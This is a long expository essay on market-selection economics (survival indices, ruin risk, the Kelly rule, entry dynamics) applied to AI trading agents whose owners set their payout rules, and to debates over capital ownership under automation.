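The households in Ramsey's model know the future. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked which traders survive when they differ in both their patience and their beliefs about the future. In the main example of *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008), traders have logarithmic utility, so doubling consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction for rich and poor. A trader with discount factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and invests the rest, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign to them.

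Suppose the outcome is the toss of a fair coin, and traders can buy one asset that pays out on heads and another that pays out on tails. Two agents have $10,000 each. The saver has a discount factor of 0.99 and believes that heads comes up 60% of the time. The accurate agent has a factor of 0.98 and knows that the coin is fair. Whoever backs the winning side shares everything the two have staked:

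| | Saver | Accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consumes | $100 | $200 |
| Stakes on heads | $5,940 | $4,900 |
| Stakes on tails | $3,960 | $4,900 |
| Wealth after heads | $10,795 | $8,905 |
| Wealth after tails | $8,805 | $10,895 |

After heads, the saver has 1.21 times as much as the accurate agent, and after tails 0.81 times as much. One heads and one tails together multiply the ratio by 0.98, so the saver falls behind by about 1% a toss despite consuming half as much. (The two agents together hold $300 less after the toss because both have consumed. In the full model a return on investment makes up for this, but it raises both agents' wealth by the same factor and so does not affect the ratio.)

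The calculation generalises. Let pₖ be the true probability of outcome k, and qᵢₖ the probability that trader i assigns to it. When outcome k occurs, the wealth of trader i relative to trader j is multiplied by

(βᵢ/βⱼ) × (qᵢₖ/qⱼₖ).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the outcomes gives the average growth rate of the ratio as sᵢ − sⱼ, where

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qᵢₖ).

This is the survival index. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's belief. It is zero if the belief is exactly right and grows as the belief gets worse. The difference between two traders' indices is a difference in growth rates, so it plays the same role as the growth advantage in the replicator equation.

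For the coin, with natural logarithms, the indices are:

| Agent | Discount factor | Belief in heads | Log of factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Saver, poor forecast | 0.99 | 60% | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |
| Saver, fair forecast | 0.99 | 55% | −0.0101 | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |

A saver who believes 55% beats the accurate agent, but one who believes 60% loses to it, and the break-even belief is about 57%. Starting from equal wealth, the 60% saver falls to 1% of the total in about 450 tosses on average, while the 55% saver needs about 900 tosses to reach 99%. Because of luck, the 60% saver still has roughly a one-in-seven chance of being richer than the accurate agent after 450 tosses.

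### Who vanishes, and why the total must be bounded

Blume and Easley prove that a trader vanishes if another trader has a higher index, meaning that the first trader's consumption tends to zero with probability one. This holds for many attitudes to risk, provided that markets are complete (traders can trade every future risk) and the total amount available to consume stays within fixed bounds.

The proof compares how much an extra dollar of consumption is worth to each trader. If one trader has a higher index than another, the dollar's value to the lower trader grows without limit relative to its value to the higher trader, at a rate equal to the gap between the indices. The higher trader can never consume more than the whole economy produces, so an extra dollar never becomes worthless to them. The relative value can therefore keep growing only if the dollar becomes infinitely valuable to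 the lower trader, which happens only as their consumption approaches zero. This step fails without an upper bound on total consumption, because the dollar's value to the higher trader could then fall toward zero instead.

Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when markets are incomplete, meaning traders cannot trade some risks, the market may favour someone with less accurate beliefs.

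Traders who tie for the highest index are a special case. Suppose two traders have the same discount factor, but one believes a fair coin comes up heads 45% of the time and the other believes 55%. Their errors are equally costly, so neither pulls ahead on average. Their relative wealth follows a random walk, and according to the results of Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, each will at times own nearly everything. The price of an asset that pays $1 on heads therefore moves between 45 and 55 cents. An observer who looked only during a long run of heads would wrongly conclude that the market had selected the trader who believes 55%.

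### Frugality and accuracy, not aggression

The index contains only the trader's discount factor and the accuracy of its beliefs, so a strong desire for wealth helps only if it makes the trader consume less or forecast better. Traders in the model take prices as given and honour every contract, which makes capture impossible. The model therefore does not show that markets punish capture, but it does show that an agent can come to own nearly everything without it.

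Aggressive risk-taking usually hurts an agent. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and agents can bet on it at even odds. If six of ten tosses come up heads, an agent that stakes 20% of its wealth on heads each time gains 22%, while one that stakes 60% loses 57%. Averaged over all possible runs of ten tosses, however, the wealth of the agent staking 60% triples and that of the other grows by about half, because a few very lucky runs raise the first agent's average.

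DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that such luck could keep overconfident traders in the market as a group even if the wealth of nearly every one of them dwindled. Blume and Easley call this a misuse of the law of large numbers. For any fixed number of traders, even the lucky ones eventually run out of luck, and the group's share of wealth goes to zero. The group survives only if one first assumes infinitely many traders and then lets time pass. When agents are easy to copy, a million reckless copies will include some spectacular successes for longer than a hundred would. An investor who sees only those successes may copy them further, even though they don't show that recklessness is a good strategy.

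Traders can also learn. Suppose the saver starts out considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely and updates correctly after each toss. If 500 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, its less accurate bets cut its wealth relative to the accurate agent's by a factor of about 25. But consuming 1% of its wealth per toss instead of 2% raises its relative wealth by a factor of about 25,600. The saver ends up about 1,000 times as rich as the accurate agent.

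An agent's losses from having to learn grow only with the logarithm of time, while its gains from saving compound. So if all the agents in a market can learn what they need to know, patience eventually determines the outcome. Markets where many AI agents run on the same few models may be close to this case, because the agents' forecasts should differ less than the payout rules their owners set.

### Money paid to the owner is consumption

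Blume and Easley's traders consume for their own enjoyment. The equivalent for an AI agent is any spending that doesn't come back as earnings, above all the profit it hands to its owner. Of the two laptop agents that started with $10,000 and earned $500 a month, the one that paid its owner $400 kept 96.2% of its $10,500, and the one that paid $100 kept 99.0%. These fractions replace the discount factor in the survival index, which makes the two agents' indexes differ by 0.029 a month. That is enough for the agent that kept more to win even if it believed that a fair coin lands heads 61% of the time and its rival made no mistakes.

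An agent that pays its owner generously is like the impatient household in Ramsey's story, no matter how well it trades, as long as its rivals trade nearly as well and pay out less.

The effect on growth depends on what the owner does with the money. If the owner spends the $400 on a holiday, it leaves the market. If the owner uses it to start a second agent with the same configuration, it counts as reinvestment in that type of agent. The relevant discount factor is therefore that of the owner and the agent combined. A frugal owner can outgrow a spendthrift who empties the agent's account every December, even if the frugal owner's agent pays out much of its profit and the spendthrift's agent retains most of it.

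Owners also choose between agents. An owner who needs income this month will prefer the agent that pays $400, while one who can wait may prefer the agent that reinvests. If that agent can keep earning 5% a month on a growing stock of laptops, its capital reaches about $25,600 after two years, and it could then pay out $1,280 a month without reducing its capital. So the agents that reinvest most will tend to belong to patient owners. These agents stop growing early if cheap laptops become scarce as more agents look for them.

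An agent can use resources without reinvesting them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a possible later stage of the economy in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that bypass human consumption. Whether this would help those systems grow depends on the purposes. An agent that rents servers to find more bargains is investing, but renting them for a project of its own that earns no return slows its growth as much as spending the same money on a holiday for its owner. Competition of this kind therefore favours only acquisition that earns back what it costs, and an agent that hoards computing power it cannot use profitably loses ground to one that puts everything into trading.

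### When types can change

These theorems assume that each trader's patience is fixed and that no new traders arrive. But an owner can easily change an AI agent's patience by editing its payout setting. If owners notice that agents with low payouts grow faster and copy the setting, reinvestment spreads through the market without any one agent or owner taking over. Once every agent has the same setting, saving gives none of them an advantage. Ramsey's conjecture is then wrong about who owns the capital, even though agents that reinvest more have replaced all the others.

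In Hayashi's model, households can pay to become more patient, for example through education, and their patience decays if they don't. Society still divides in two when the return on capital stays constant or falls only slowly as capital grows. Households that start with enough wealth and patience invest in more patience, which makes them save more. The rest stop investing in patience, save less and perish economically.

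In other models that Hayashi surveys, a household becomes less patient as it consumes more, which allows several types to coexist. Similarly, an owner whose agent has made them rich may start withdrawing 5% a month instead of 1%, and the agent's lead then stops growing.

### What changes in a growing economy

If an economy's output keeps growing, total consumption is no longer bounded, and preferences that had no effect on survival begin to matter. Everyone can expect to be richer later, and some people respond by spending more now, since an extra dollar will be worth little to them when they are rich. How strongly they respond depends on how steeply the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, which economists often summarise with a number γ. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

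For traders of this kind in an economy that grows at rate g per period, Blume and Easley's calculation amounts to a new index:

sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)g.

Suppose two agents both know that the coin is fair. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and a γ of 2, and the other has a discount factor of 0.98 and a γ of 1. Without growth, the more patient agent ends up with everything because its index is higher, at −0.0101 against −0.0202. If the economy grows by 2% per period, the patient agent's index falls to −0.0301 while the other's stays the same, so the less patient agent ends up with everything. This happens whenever growth exceeds about 1% per period.

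Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the result would be the same in a world without risk. The result depends on how willing a trader is to postpone consumption.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows. Those with wrong beliefs can't survive in the long run if all investors have identical preferences, but in simulations with realistic numbers their elimination was "excessively slow." If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate. Accurate beliefs therefore protect an investor less in a growing economy than in one of bounded size.

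The growth term reflects how traders choose to respond to growth, so it disappears for agents that follow a fixed rule. If one agent always pays out 2% of its wealth each month and another always pays out 1%, the first falls behind at the same rate whether or not the economy grows. Many owners may well prefer simple rules like this. In that case, the original index is the better guide, with the fraction of wealth retained in place of the discount factor.

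A type's share of wealth can also be a poor measure of its influence. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, found that traders with wrong beliefs can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible. The same researchers found elsewhere that such traders can survive without affecting prices.

### The dispute over capital and automation

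In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow for generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all work. (Trammell is an economist and Patel hosts a podcast.)

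Their explanation for the past is that capital needs labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich saved more, returns on capital fell and wages rose. If robots can swing the hammers, this correction stops. The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero, and those who save most grow richer relative to everyone else. In Becker's economy, the 99 households without capital could live on their wages, but full automation would leave them with almost no income of their own.

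Trammell and Patel expect the world to belong eventually to those who start out richest, save the most, invest by something like the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. The Kelly rule maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, and the agent that staked 20% on the biased coin was following it.

AI agents may differ most from families in their ability to commit to a policy. If one family has a discount factor of 0.99 and another has 0.98, an heir who spends half of the first family's fortune wipes out about 68 years of its relative gains. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to get AIs to commit to a policy, and an agent with a fixed payout rule has no heirs who might overspend. A modest advantage in saving could then compound for much longer than it has in most families.

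High returns would also speed up selection, so the slow pace that Yan found in financial markets would not be reassuring in a high-return economy. Suppose one owner reinvests 90% of their income from capital and another reinvests 50%, and the more frugal owner starts with 1% of their combined wealth. The frugal owner needs about 240 years to catch up if capital earns 5% a year, but only about 19 years if it earns 100%.

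In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would ever leave workers with a negligible share of income. He argues that unless labour becomes worthless, capital would have to grow without limit for that to happen. However much capital had already accumulated, its return would have to stay above depreciation plus savers' impatience (their time-preference rate). Shortages of land or energy could lower the return, and fast progress raises depreciation by making last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips, which run most AI models, lose 30% of their value a year. An owner with a time-preference rate of 3% would keep buying chips only while they earned more than about 33% a year. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might well rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

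This is a good objection to the claim that the owners of capital will receive all income, but it doesn't affect the claim about who those owners will be. In Becker's economy, too, capital stops growing at a finite level, and the most patient household owns all of it. Albrecht measures inequality as the split between workers and owners of capital, which leaves out the competition among owners that concerned Ramsey.

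Trammell and Patel's proposed remedies would affect that competition. They favour a progressive tax on capital and also consider a legal minimum on spending, like the 5% of assets that American foundations must pay out each year. If a 5% minimum applied to everyone and nobody could evade it, no trader could have an effective discount factor above 0.95. Traders who wanted to save more would all tie on patience, and accuracy would determine which of them gained wealth. An owner who withdraws the same percentage from each of their agents creates the same kind of tie on a small scale.

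In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the conclusion of Trammell and Patel's essay follows from its premises but rejects some of those premises, especially the unstated one that people will keep owning the capital. He argues that if AIs may own property, the best returns will go to AIs that somebody has instructed to seek them, and those AIs will end up with everything. A reader of the essay added that AIs would know more than people about new kinds of capital, so people could not protect themselves by buying a little of everything.

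The survival index gives Zvi's argument some support, but the argument doesn't depend on AIs earning better returns. If people have equally good AI advisers, as Trammell and Patel assume for those with equal budgets, the two sides' forecasts will be about equally accurate, but people will still have to spend some of their wealth on food. An AI that owned its capital and consumed nothing would have an effective discount factor of 1. It could believe that a fair coin lands heads 59% of the time and still accumulate wealth faster than a perfectly informed person who spends 2% of their wealth each period.

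But such an AI would have to own its wealth and earn at least enough to cover the cost of running its servers. When an agent spends from its user's account, the user decides how much to withdraw, so even an agent that tries to reinvest every cent can't build up wealth if the user keeps spending the proceeds.

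## How do capital limits and bankruptcy change which agents survive?

In the models of saving, a trader's wealth can shrink towards nothing without forcing it to close. The trader can also insure against any risk and borrow against everything it will earn later. But a laptop agent has to stop trading if it can't pay for its servers, and few lenders would accept its future profits as security. The harshest limit on its capital is ruin, which means it has no money left and is out of the market unless somebody gives it more.

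### Profit maximisers that are sure to fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, showed that the risk of ruin can reverse the outcome the market selection hypothesis predicts. They define profit as the expected total of payments to a firm's owners, with later payments discounted. In their model, a firm that maximises profit is sure to fail in finite time, while firms that hold back more money have a chance of surviving forever.

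Modeling an agent's balance as a random walk shows why reserves matter so much. Suppose cheap laptops are scarce, so extra money in the agent's account earns nothing. The agent makes $500 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. In units of $500, its balance has a drift of m = 1 and a variance of s² = 4 per month.

Let R(y) be the probability that a balance of y ever falls to zero. To lose y + z, the agent must first lose z and then lose y. Its past results don't affect its future ones, so R(y + z) = R(y)R(z), which means that R(y) = exp(−ky) for some number k. The chance of eventual ruin must also be the same before a month's trading as it is on average afterwards. If X is the month's result, exp(−kX) must therefore average 1. For normally distributed results, its average is exp(−km + k²s²/2), which equals 1 when k = 2m/s². Hence

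R(y) = exp(−2my/s²).

(This is exact if the balance moves continuously, as the figures below assume. If the agent could fail only at the end of a month, its risk with $2,000 in reserve and no payments to its owner would be roughly 7.5% instead of 13.5%.)

With $2,000 in reserve (y = 4), the agent has a 13.5% chance of eventually going broke. With $5,000 (y = 10), the chance is 0.7%. A fixed monthly payment to the owner reduces the drift, and with it the protection that any given reserve provides:

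| Monthly payment to owner | Risk of ruin with $2,000 | With $5,000 | With $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 13.5% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| $100 | 20% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| $400 | 67% | 37% | 13.5% |
| $500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dutta and Radner prove that an agent that maximises profit instead sets a ceiling on its reserve, pays its owner nothing while the balance is below the ceiling, and pays out everything above it. Each extra dollar in reserve reduces the chance of ruin by less than the one before, so at some point the owner would rather have the dollar. Because the reserve can't grow past the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt the agent.

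Bankruptcy may come very late. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, an owner with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 would set the ceiling at about $4,200, and an agent that starts there would last ten years on average. With a factor of 0.99, the ceiling would be about $7,600 and the average life about 330 years.

By contrast, an agent that pays its owner $100 a month will have roughly $240,000 in its account if it survives for 50 years. It has no use for this money except as insurance. It is a resource-acquiring agent because it keeps far more than its task needs, and its savings make it very hard to ruin.

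Newcomers don't change the long-run result. If 50 agents of each kind start every year with $4,200 each, about 500 profit maximisers are in business after 50 years, and their number has stopped growing because as many fail each year as start. There are about 2,400 hoarders, and their number is still growing. With the more patient owners and starting reserves of $7,600, there are about 2,300 to 2,500 agents of each kind after 50 years, so selection has had little effect by then.

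### Why an owner might not put up with a hoarder

An owner with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 values $100 a month at no more than about $2,000. The hoarder's account held $4,200 at the start, so this owner would do better to empty it. It therefore isn't obvious why anyone would fund such an agent.

Dutta and Radner answer that investors require only the market rate of return. If a firm could earn more, its founder can pay investors that rate and leave the founder's own share of the profits in the firm as a reserve. A laptop agent has no such share unless its owner grants it one. Dutta and Radner also concede that shareholders might remove a manager who piles up assets, though a takeover can cost too much to be worthwhile. An agent's owner, by contrast, can empty its account at almost no cost.

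Refilling an account is nearly as easy. Dutta and Radner mostly assume that nobody rescues a failed firm, or that each rescue costs more than the last. But a profit-maximising agent with $4,200 in reserve is worth about $10,000 to the impatient owner. If the agent goes broke, the owner gains from putting in another $4,200 unless the rescue's other costs exceed about $5,800. Ruin is therefore final mainly when the owner has run out of money or lost confidence in the agent. Loss of confidence may be common, because a long run of bad luck looks much like bad trading. Dutta and Radner mention that investors who know less than the manager may have good reason to dismiss the manager after large enough losses.

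The market selection hypothesis also holds among firms with start-up costs that they can't recover if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund nothing else. Even a short delay in copying makes the hypothesis fail. AI agents come closer to meeting this condition than restaurants or factories do, since copying an agent takes minutes. But copying a laptop agent doesn't copy its supply of cheap laptops, so the thousandth copy will earn less than the first.

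Hoarders do not necessarily own the most, even where they survive longest. Dutta and Radner cite an earlier model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that put survival first come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Staking too much

So far the agent has traded on the same scale however much money it had. If it can invest all its capital, it also has to decide how much to risk on each bet. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For the earlier even-odds bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, that stake was 20% of the agent's capital.

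To see why, suppose the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per round. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The general rule for even odds is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

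The table shows what happens to $10,000 over 100 rounds if the agent wins exactly 60 of them:

| Stake | Average gain per round | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $45,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $74,900 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $7,800 |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | $2 |

An agent that stakes 40% of its wealth on the same favorable bet as the others has a higher average gain than the Kelly bettor, yet its wealth slowly shrinks, because a loss of 40% followed by a gain of 40% leaves it with 84% of what it had. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. Agents that acquire resources too aggressively therefore eliminate themselves, even if no rival, regulator or customer objects.

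Overestimating the odds of winning can do more harm than underestimating them. Suppose an agent repeatedly makes an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. If it believes it wins 70% of the time, it stakes 40% of its capital under the Kelly rule and loses money over time. If it believes it wins 55% of the time, it stakes 10% and still gets about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. An agent unsure of its edge therefore has a reason to stake less than its best estimate suggests.

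This penalty for aggression applies to agents that must rely on their own capital. Suppose one owner runs ten agents that each stake 40%, and redistributes their money equally after every round. If the ten make independent bets, the total grows by about 7% a round, much faster than a single Kelly bettor's wealth. If they all make the same bet, the total shrinks just as one agent's wealth would. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news may well make similar bets. If they do, the owner gains little safety by spreading money among them.

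In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else bets. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection favours the trading rule with the fastest expected growth in wealth share. If one trader's rule is always the best by this measure, that trader ends up with all the wealth and sets the prices. Once traders who know that heads comes up 60% of the time hold nearly all the wealth, an asset that pays $1 on heads costs about 60 cents instead of 50, so buying it is no longer a favourable bet.

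Blume and Easley add that a perfectly rational trader can lose out in this process. A trader who strongly dislikes risk may sensibly invest too cautiously to maximise growth, but their wealth then grows more slowly than that of a trader who follows the growth-maximising rule by accident.

### Growing from earnings or from investors' money

An agent's staking and saving rules determine its growth only if the agent finances itself. Friedman had two arguments for market selection, one about firms that grow from their earnings and one about firms that attract outside money. Blume and Easley (2002) examined them separately in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, using models without chance.

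In their retained-earnings model, each firm has one owner, who can't borrow, lend or invest in any other firm. The firm buys this period's inputs with what the owner left in it last period, and its growth depends roughly on its return multiplied by the owner's discount factor. If owners are equally patient and a badly run firm doesn't become more efficient as it grows, a profit maximiser drives out a firm that has the same technology but keeps earning less. This may not happen if owners differ in patience. For example, a firm with a 4% return and a discount factor of 0.99 (1.04 × 0.99 = 1.0296) grows slightly faster than one with a 5% return and a discount factor of 0.98 (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.0290).

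So far this supports Friedman, but the surviving firms don't always serve their customers well. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms make goods that buyers want together, like printers and ink. When the printer firm has too much capital, it makes too many printers, their price collapses and the firm loses money. Meanwhile, the ink firm makes large profits, expands and makes too much ink in the next period. If buyers need the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, the cycle never dies out and can become chaotic.

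In another example, two specialised firms could together supply everything most efficiently, but they compete with two less efficient firms that each make both goods. If prices swing violently enough, both specialists vanish. The likely reason, as with the Kelly rule, is that large gains and losses compound to less than steady returns, and a firm that sells both goods has steadier returns. Blume and Easley point out that if the specialists merged, so that one owner could move capital between them, the inefficient firms would vanish instead. An agent that takes over unrelated lines of business may therefore outlast better specialists simply because agents can't get outside money in a bad year.

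Outside investors solve this problem if they all forecast returns correctly. Badly run firms then receive no money, which leaves none for selection to remove. When investors disagree, whether a firm grows or shrinks depends on how its backers fare, so selection acts on the investors.

Blume and Easley illustrate this with an investor who always puts 87.5% of their savings into one technology and the rest into another that is plainly inferior. An efficient market would put about 53% into the first technology and nothing into the inferior one. A second investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were sensible. Unless the second investor starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth, the first investor keeps between 29% and 62% of it indefinitely, and the inferior technology stays in use.

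Blume and Easley chose the sensible investor's rule to produce this result, and other rules of the same form lead to the efficient outcome. The example shows that such a market is possible but not that it is likely. If an investor always predicted returns correctly, whatever anyone else did, the investor who funds inferior firms would lose everything, at least when both save the same fraction of their wealth. Blume and Easley doubt that real investors could know so much about one another.

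A wasteful, acquisitive AI agent can stay in business as long as an investor is willing and able to fund it. Without that funding, an agent that buys more computing power than it can use would soon run down its own earnings.

### When traders cannot make the bets they want

Accurate traders take money from inaccurate ones by betting against them, which isn't always possible in an incomplete market. Blume and Easley describe a trader with wrong beliefs who survives because the market has no asset that a better-informed trader could use to bet against them.

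Wrong beliefs can also change how much other people save, by moving prices. Suppose an asset will pay $105 in a year, but optimists expect $120 and bid its price up to $110. An accurate trader who buys it will lose 4.5%, so they may sensibly decide to spend more now and save less. The optimists lose money on the asset too, but they save more and can end up with most of the wealth. In Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, accurate traders disappear from some incomplete markets in this way, even though they make the best savings decisions available to them.

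This should be less of a problem for an agent whose owner has fixed the fraction of its wealth it pays out. Like a trader with logarithmic utility, it doesn't save less when returns fall. The economist Alvaro Sandroni has noted that traders with logarithmic utility and correct expectations have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates two people who share a fixed total income. Each year, a fair coin decides who gets two-thirds of it and who gets one-third. One person knows the coin is fair, while the other, a pessimist, thinks their own bad outcome has a 55% chance. If they can trade every risk, the pessimist bets too heavily on bad years. After 100 years, the pessimist owes about three years' income on average, and their share of consumption has fallen from 49% to 43%. The pessimist blames these losses on bad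 luck and expects to recover.

If the two can only save or borrow at a fixed rate of interest, the result reverses. The pessimist can't bet on bad years, so they prepare for them by saving. After 100 years, the pessimist has savings worth almost two years' income, and their share of consumption has risen to 53%. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2014) reports that three of the same economists had earlier called this "survival by precautionary saving."

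An agent that exaggerates the risk of a bad month could grow in the same way. It would keep too large a reserve, but in a market without insurance this error makes it richer than an agent that judges the risk correctly. The person in the simulation doesn't benefit, because they put off too much consumption given the true odds. The owner of an overcautious agent doesn't benefit either, because much of the money stays in the agent's account when the owner would rather spend it.

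### What borrowing limits protect

A limit on debt can stop people from losing everything, even when they can trade every risk. Blume and colleagues ran simulations lasting 10,000 years with different debt limits. When the pessimist could owe up to 16 years' income, it averaged about ten years' income in debt and 28% of all consumption. When it could owe only two years' income, it averaged about a quarter of a year's income in debt and 48% of consumption. The borrowing limit caps such losses, whereas a tax on trades only slows them. The most protective limit in the example was 36% of a year's income, slightly more than people with correct beliefs would borrow to smooth out good and bad years.

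Borrowing limits protect people because creditors can't take their future wages. In Cao's model, people who lose their bets give up the assets they pledged as collateral but keep their future wages and start trading again, so everyone survives, whatever they believe. AI agents have no such wages, so a borrowing limit does much less for an agent than for its owner. An owner with a salary can lose everything they put into one laptop agent and fund another next month.

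Cao also finds that borrowing can hurt the people most eager to acquire an asset. When nobody can borrow or bet on a fall in the price, traders who are too optimistic about the asset put off consumption to buy more of it. This pushes up the price, which makes them richer. When they can borrow against the asset, they take on too much debt and end up with little wealth. If AI agents overestimated the future value of computing power, a ban on borrowing might help them accumulate it. However, Cao's example uses particular numbers and a single asset in fixed supply, whereas manufacturers make more chips when the price is high.

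Limits on where people can trade also weaken selection. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) find that if traders are equally patient and have correct beliefs, and the only difference between them is that some can trade additional assets, all of them survive. So an agent that some shopping sites refuse to serve may have fewer opportunities than its rivals without eventually losing everything to them. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, find that traders with a range of beliefs, some of them wrong, can survive in incomplete markets, however patient or impatient they are.

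### Hoarding, caution and weak selection

The risk of bankruptcy favours agents that hoard money when nobody refills an empty account and the owner can't, or doesn't, withdraw the surplus. When insurance is unavailable, agents that overestimate the risk of bad months also have an advantage, because they save more than agents that judge the risk correctly. Both advantages come from holding money in reserve, so an agent loses them if it spends its reserve on computing power it can't use or resell.

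When agents must grow from their own capital, selection favours caution in the size of each bet. This caution differs from hoarding, because agents that stake too little also fall behind. Borrowing limits, unavailable bets and disagreement among investors weaken selection overall, because they let agents or their backers survive mistakes that would otherwise make them lose everything. Selection also weakens when an owner refills failed agents' accounts. The hoarders lose their advantage, but the agents that stake 40% on every bet also stay in business.

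## Does the entry of new competitors stop accumulators from taking over?

Most of the models so far have a fixed set of traders. In a real market, new owners keep funding new agents with money from outside the market, such as a salary. If enough of this money goes to restrained agents, acquisitive agents can keep growing faster than the others without ever owning everything.

### The replicator equation with entry

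Let x be the share of wealth that acquisitive agents hold, and suppose their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by g per period. Newcomers bring in wealth at a rate m, measured as a fraction of all the wealth already in the market, and a fraction q of it belongs to acquisitive agents. If total wealth is W, entry adds mqW to the acquisitive agents' wealth and mW to the total, which changes their share at the rate m(q − x). Adding this to the effect of unequal growth gives

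dx/dt = gx(1 − x) + m(q − x).

Faster growth always pushes the share up, while entry pulls it towards q. If no newcomers are acquisitive (q = 0), the share settles where g(1 − x) = m, or

x = 1 − m/g.

With g at 5% and m at 2%, acquisitive agents end up with 60% of the wealth, but if m exceeds g, they end up with nothing. Entry also slows them down. At the same 5% and 2% rates, they take about 190 periods to grow from 1% of all wealth to half, compared with 92 without newcomers.

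Even a few acquisitive newcomers keep the trait in the market for good. The table shows where the share settles when g is 5%:

| Acquisitive part of newcomers' wealth (q) | Entry of 2% per period | Entry of 6% | Entry of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 17% |
| 50% | 84% | 68% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Population geneticists use much the same equation for an island that receives immigrants from a continent. According to *The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* (2013), a gene variant that does better on the island survives only below a critical migration rate if all immigrants carry the other variant, but both variants persist if immigrants carry both. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) notes that this kind of immigration is mathematically a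 special case of mutation. An owner who arbitrarily changes an existing agent's payout rule therefore affects the shares in the same way as a newcomer with the same amount of money.

### Counting money, not newcomers

If laptop agents hold $10 million between them, m is 2% whether a thousand newcomers a month bring $200 each or one brings $200,000. If the market's wealth then grows to $40 million and newcomers still bring $200,000 a month, m falls to 0.5%. With g at 5% and no acquisitive newcomers, the acquisitive share then settles at 90% instead of 60%. So entry keeps restraining accumulators only if newcomers' money grows along with the market's wealth.

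High turnover among firms can therefore be a misleading guide to how much wealth newcomers hold. In *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, Hopenhayn (1992) reports that more than 40% of manufacturing firms disappear over five years, or roughly 10% a year, and new ones replace them. But he also cites evidence that older groups of firms tend to be larger, so newcomers' share of the wealth is probably well below their share of the firms.

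### When newcomers copy the winners

So far q has been fixed, which assumes that newcomers ignore what is happening in the market. Suppose instead that they copy existing agents in proportion to wealth, so that q = x. The entry term then disappears from the equation, and the acquisitive trait takes over as fast as it would in a closed market.

Entry still dilutes every agent's market share. With entry of 2% per period, an agent that starts with 1% of the market and grows as fast as the average existing agent holds only 0.3% after 60 periods. But entry dilutes acquisitiveness across the market only if newcomers are less acquisitive than the agents already there.

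Copying doesn't have to be universal to have a large effect. Suppose a fraction c of newcomers' money goes to agents copied in proportion to wealth and the rest goes to restrained agents. Then q = cx, and the acquisitive share settles at

x = 1 − m(1 − c)/g.

When the entry rate m is 2% and g is 5%, accumulators' share rises from 60% to 80% if half of newcomers copy incumbents, and to 96% if nine-tenths do. An entry rate of 6% would eliminate the trait if no newcomers copied incumbents, but accumulators keep a 40% share if half copy and 88% if nine-tenths do.

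Newcomers may also favour successful agents more strongly than this. If each newcomer compares two existing agents and copies the faster-growing one, the entry term becomes mx(1 − x), and the trait spreads as if its growth advantage were g + m. Entry then helps acquisitive agents, which go from 1% to half of all wealth in about 66 periods instead of 92.

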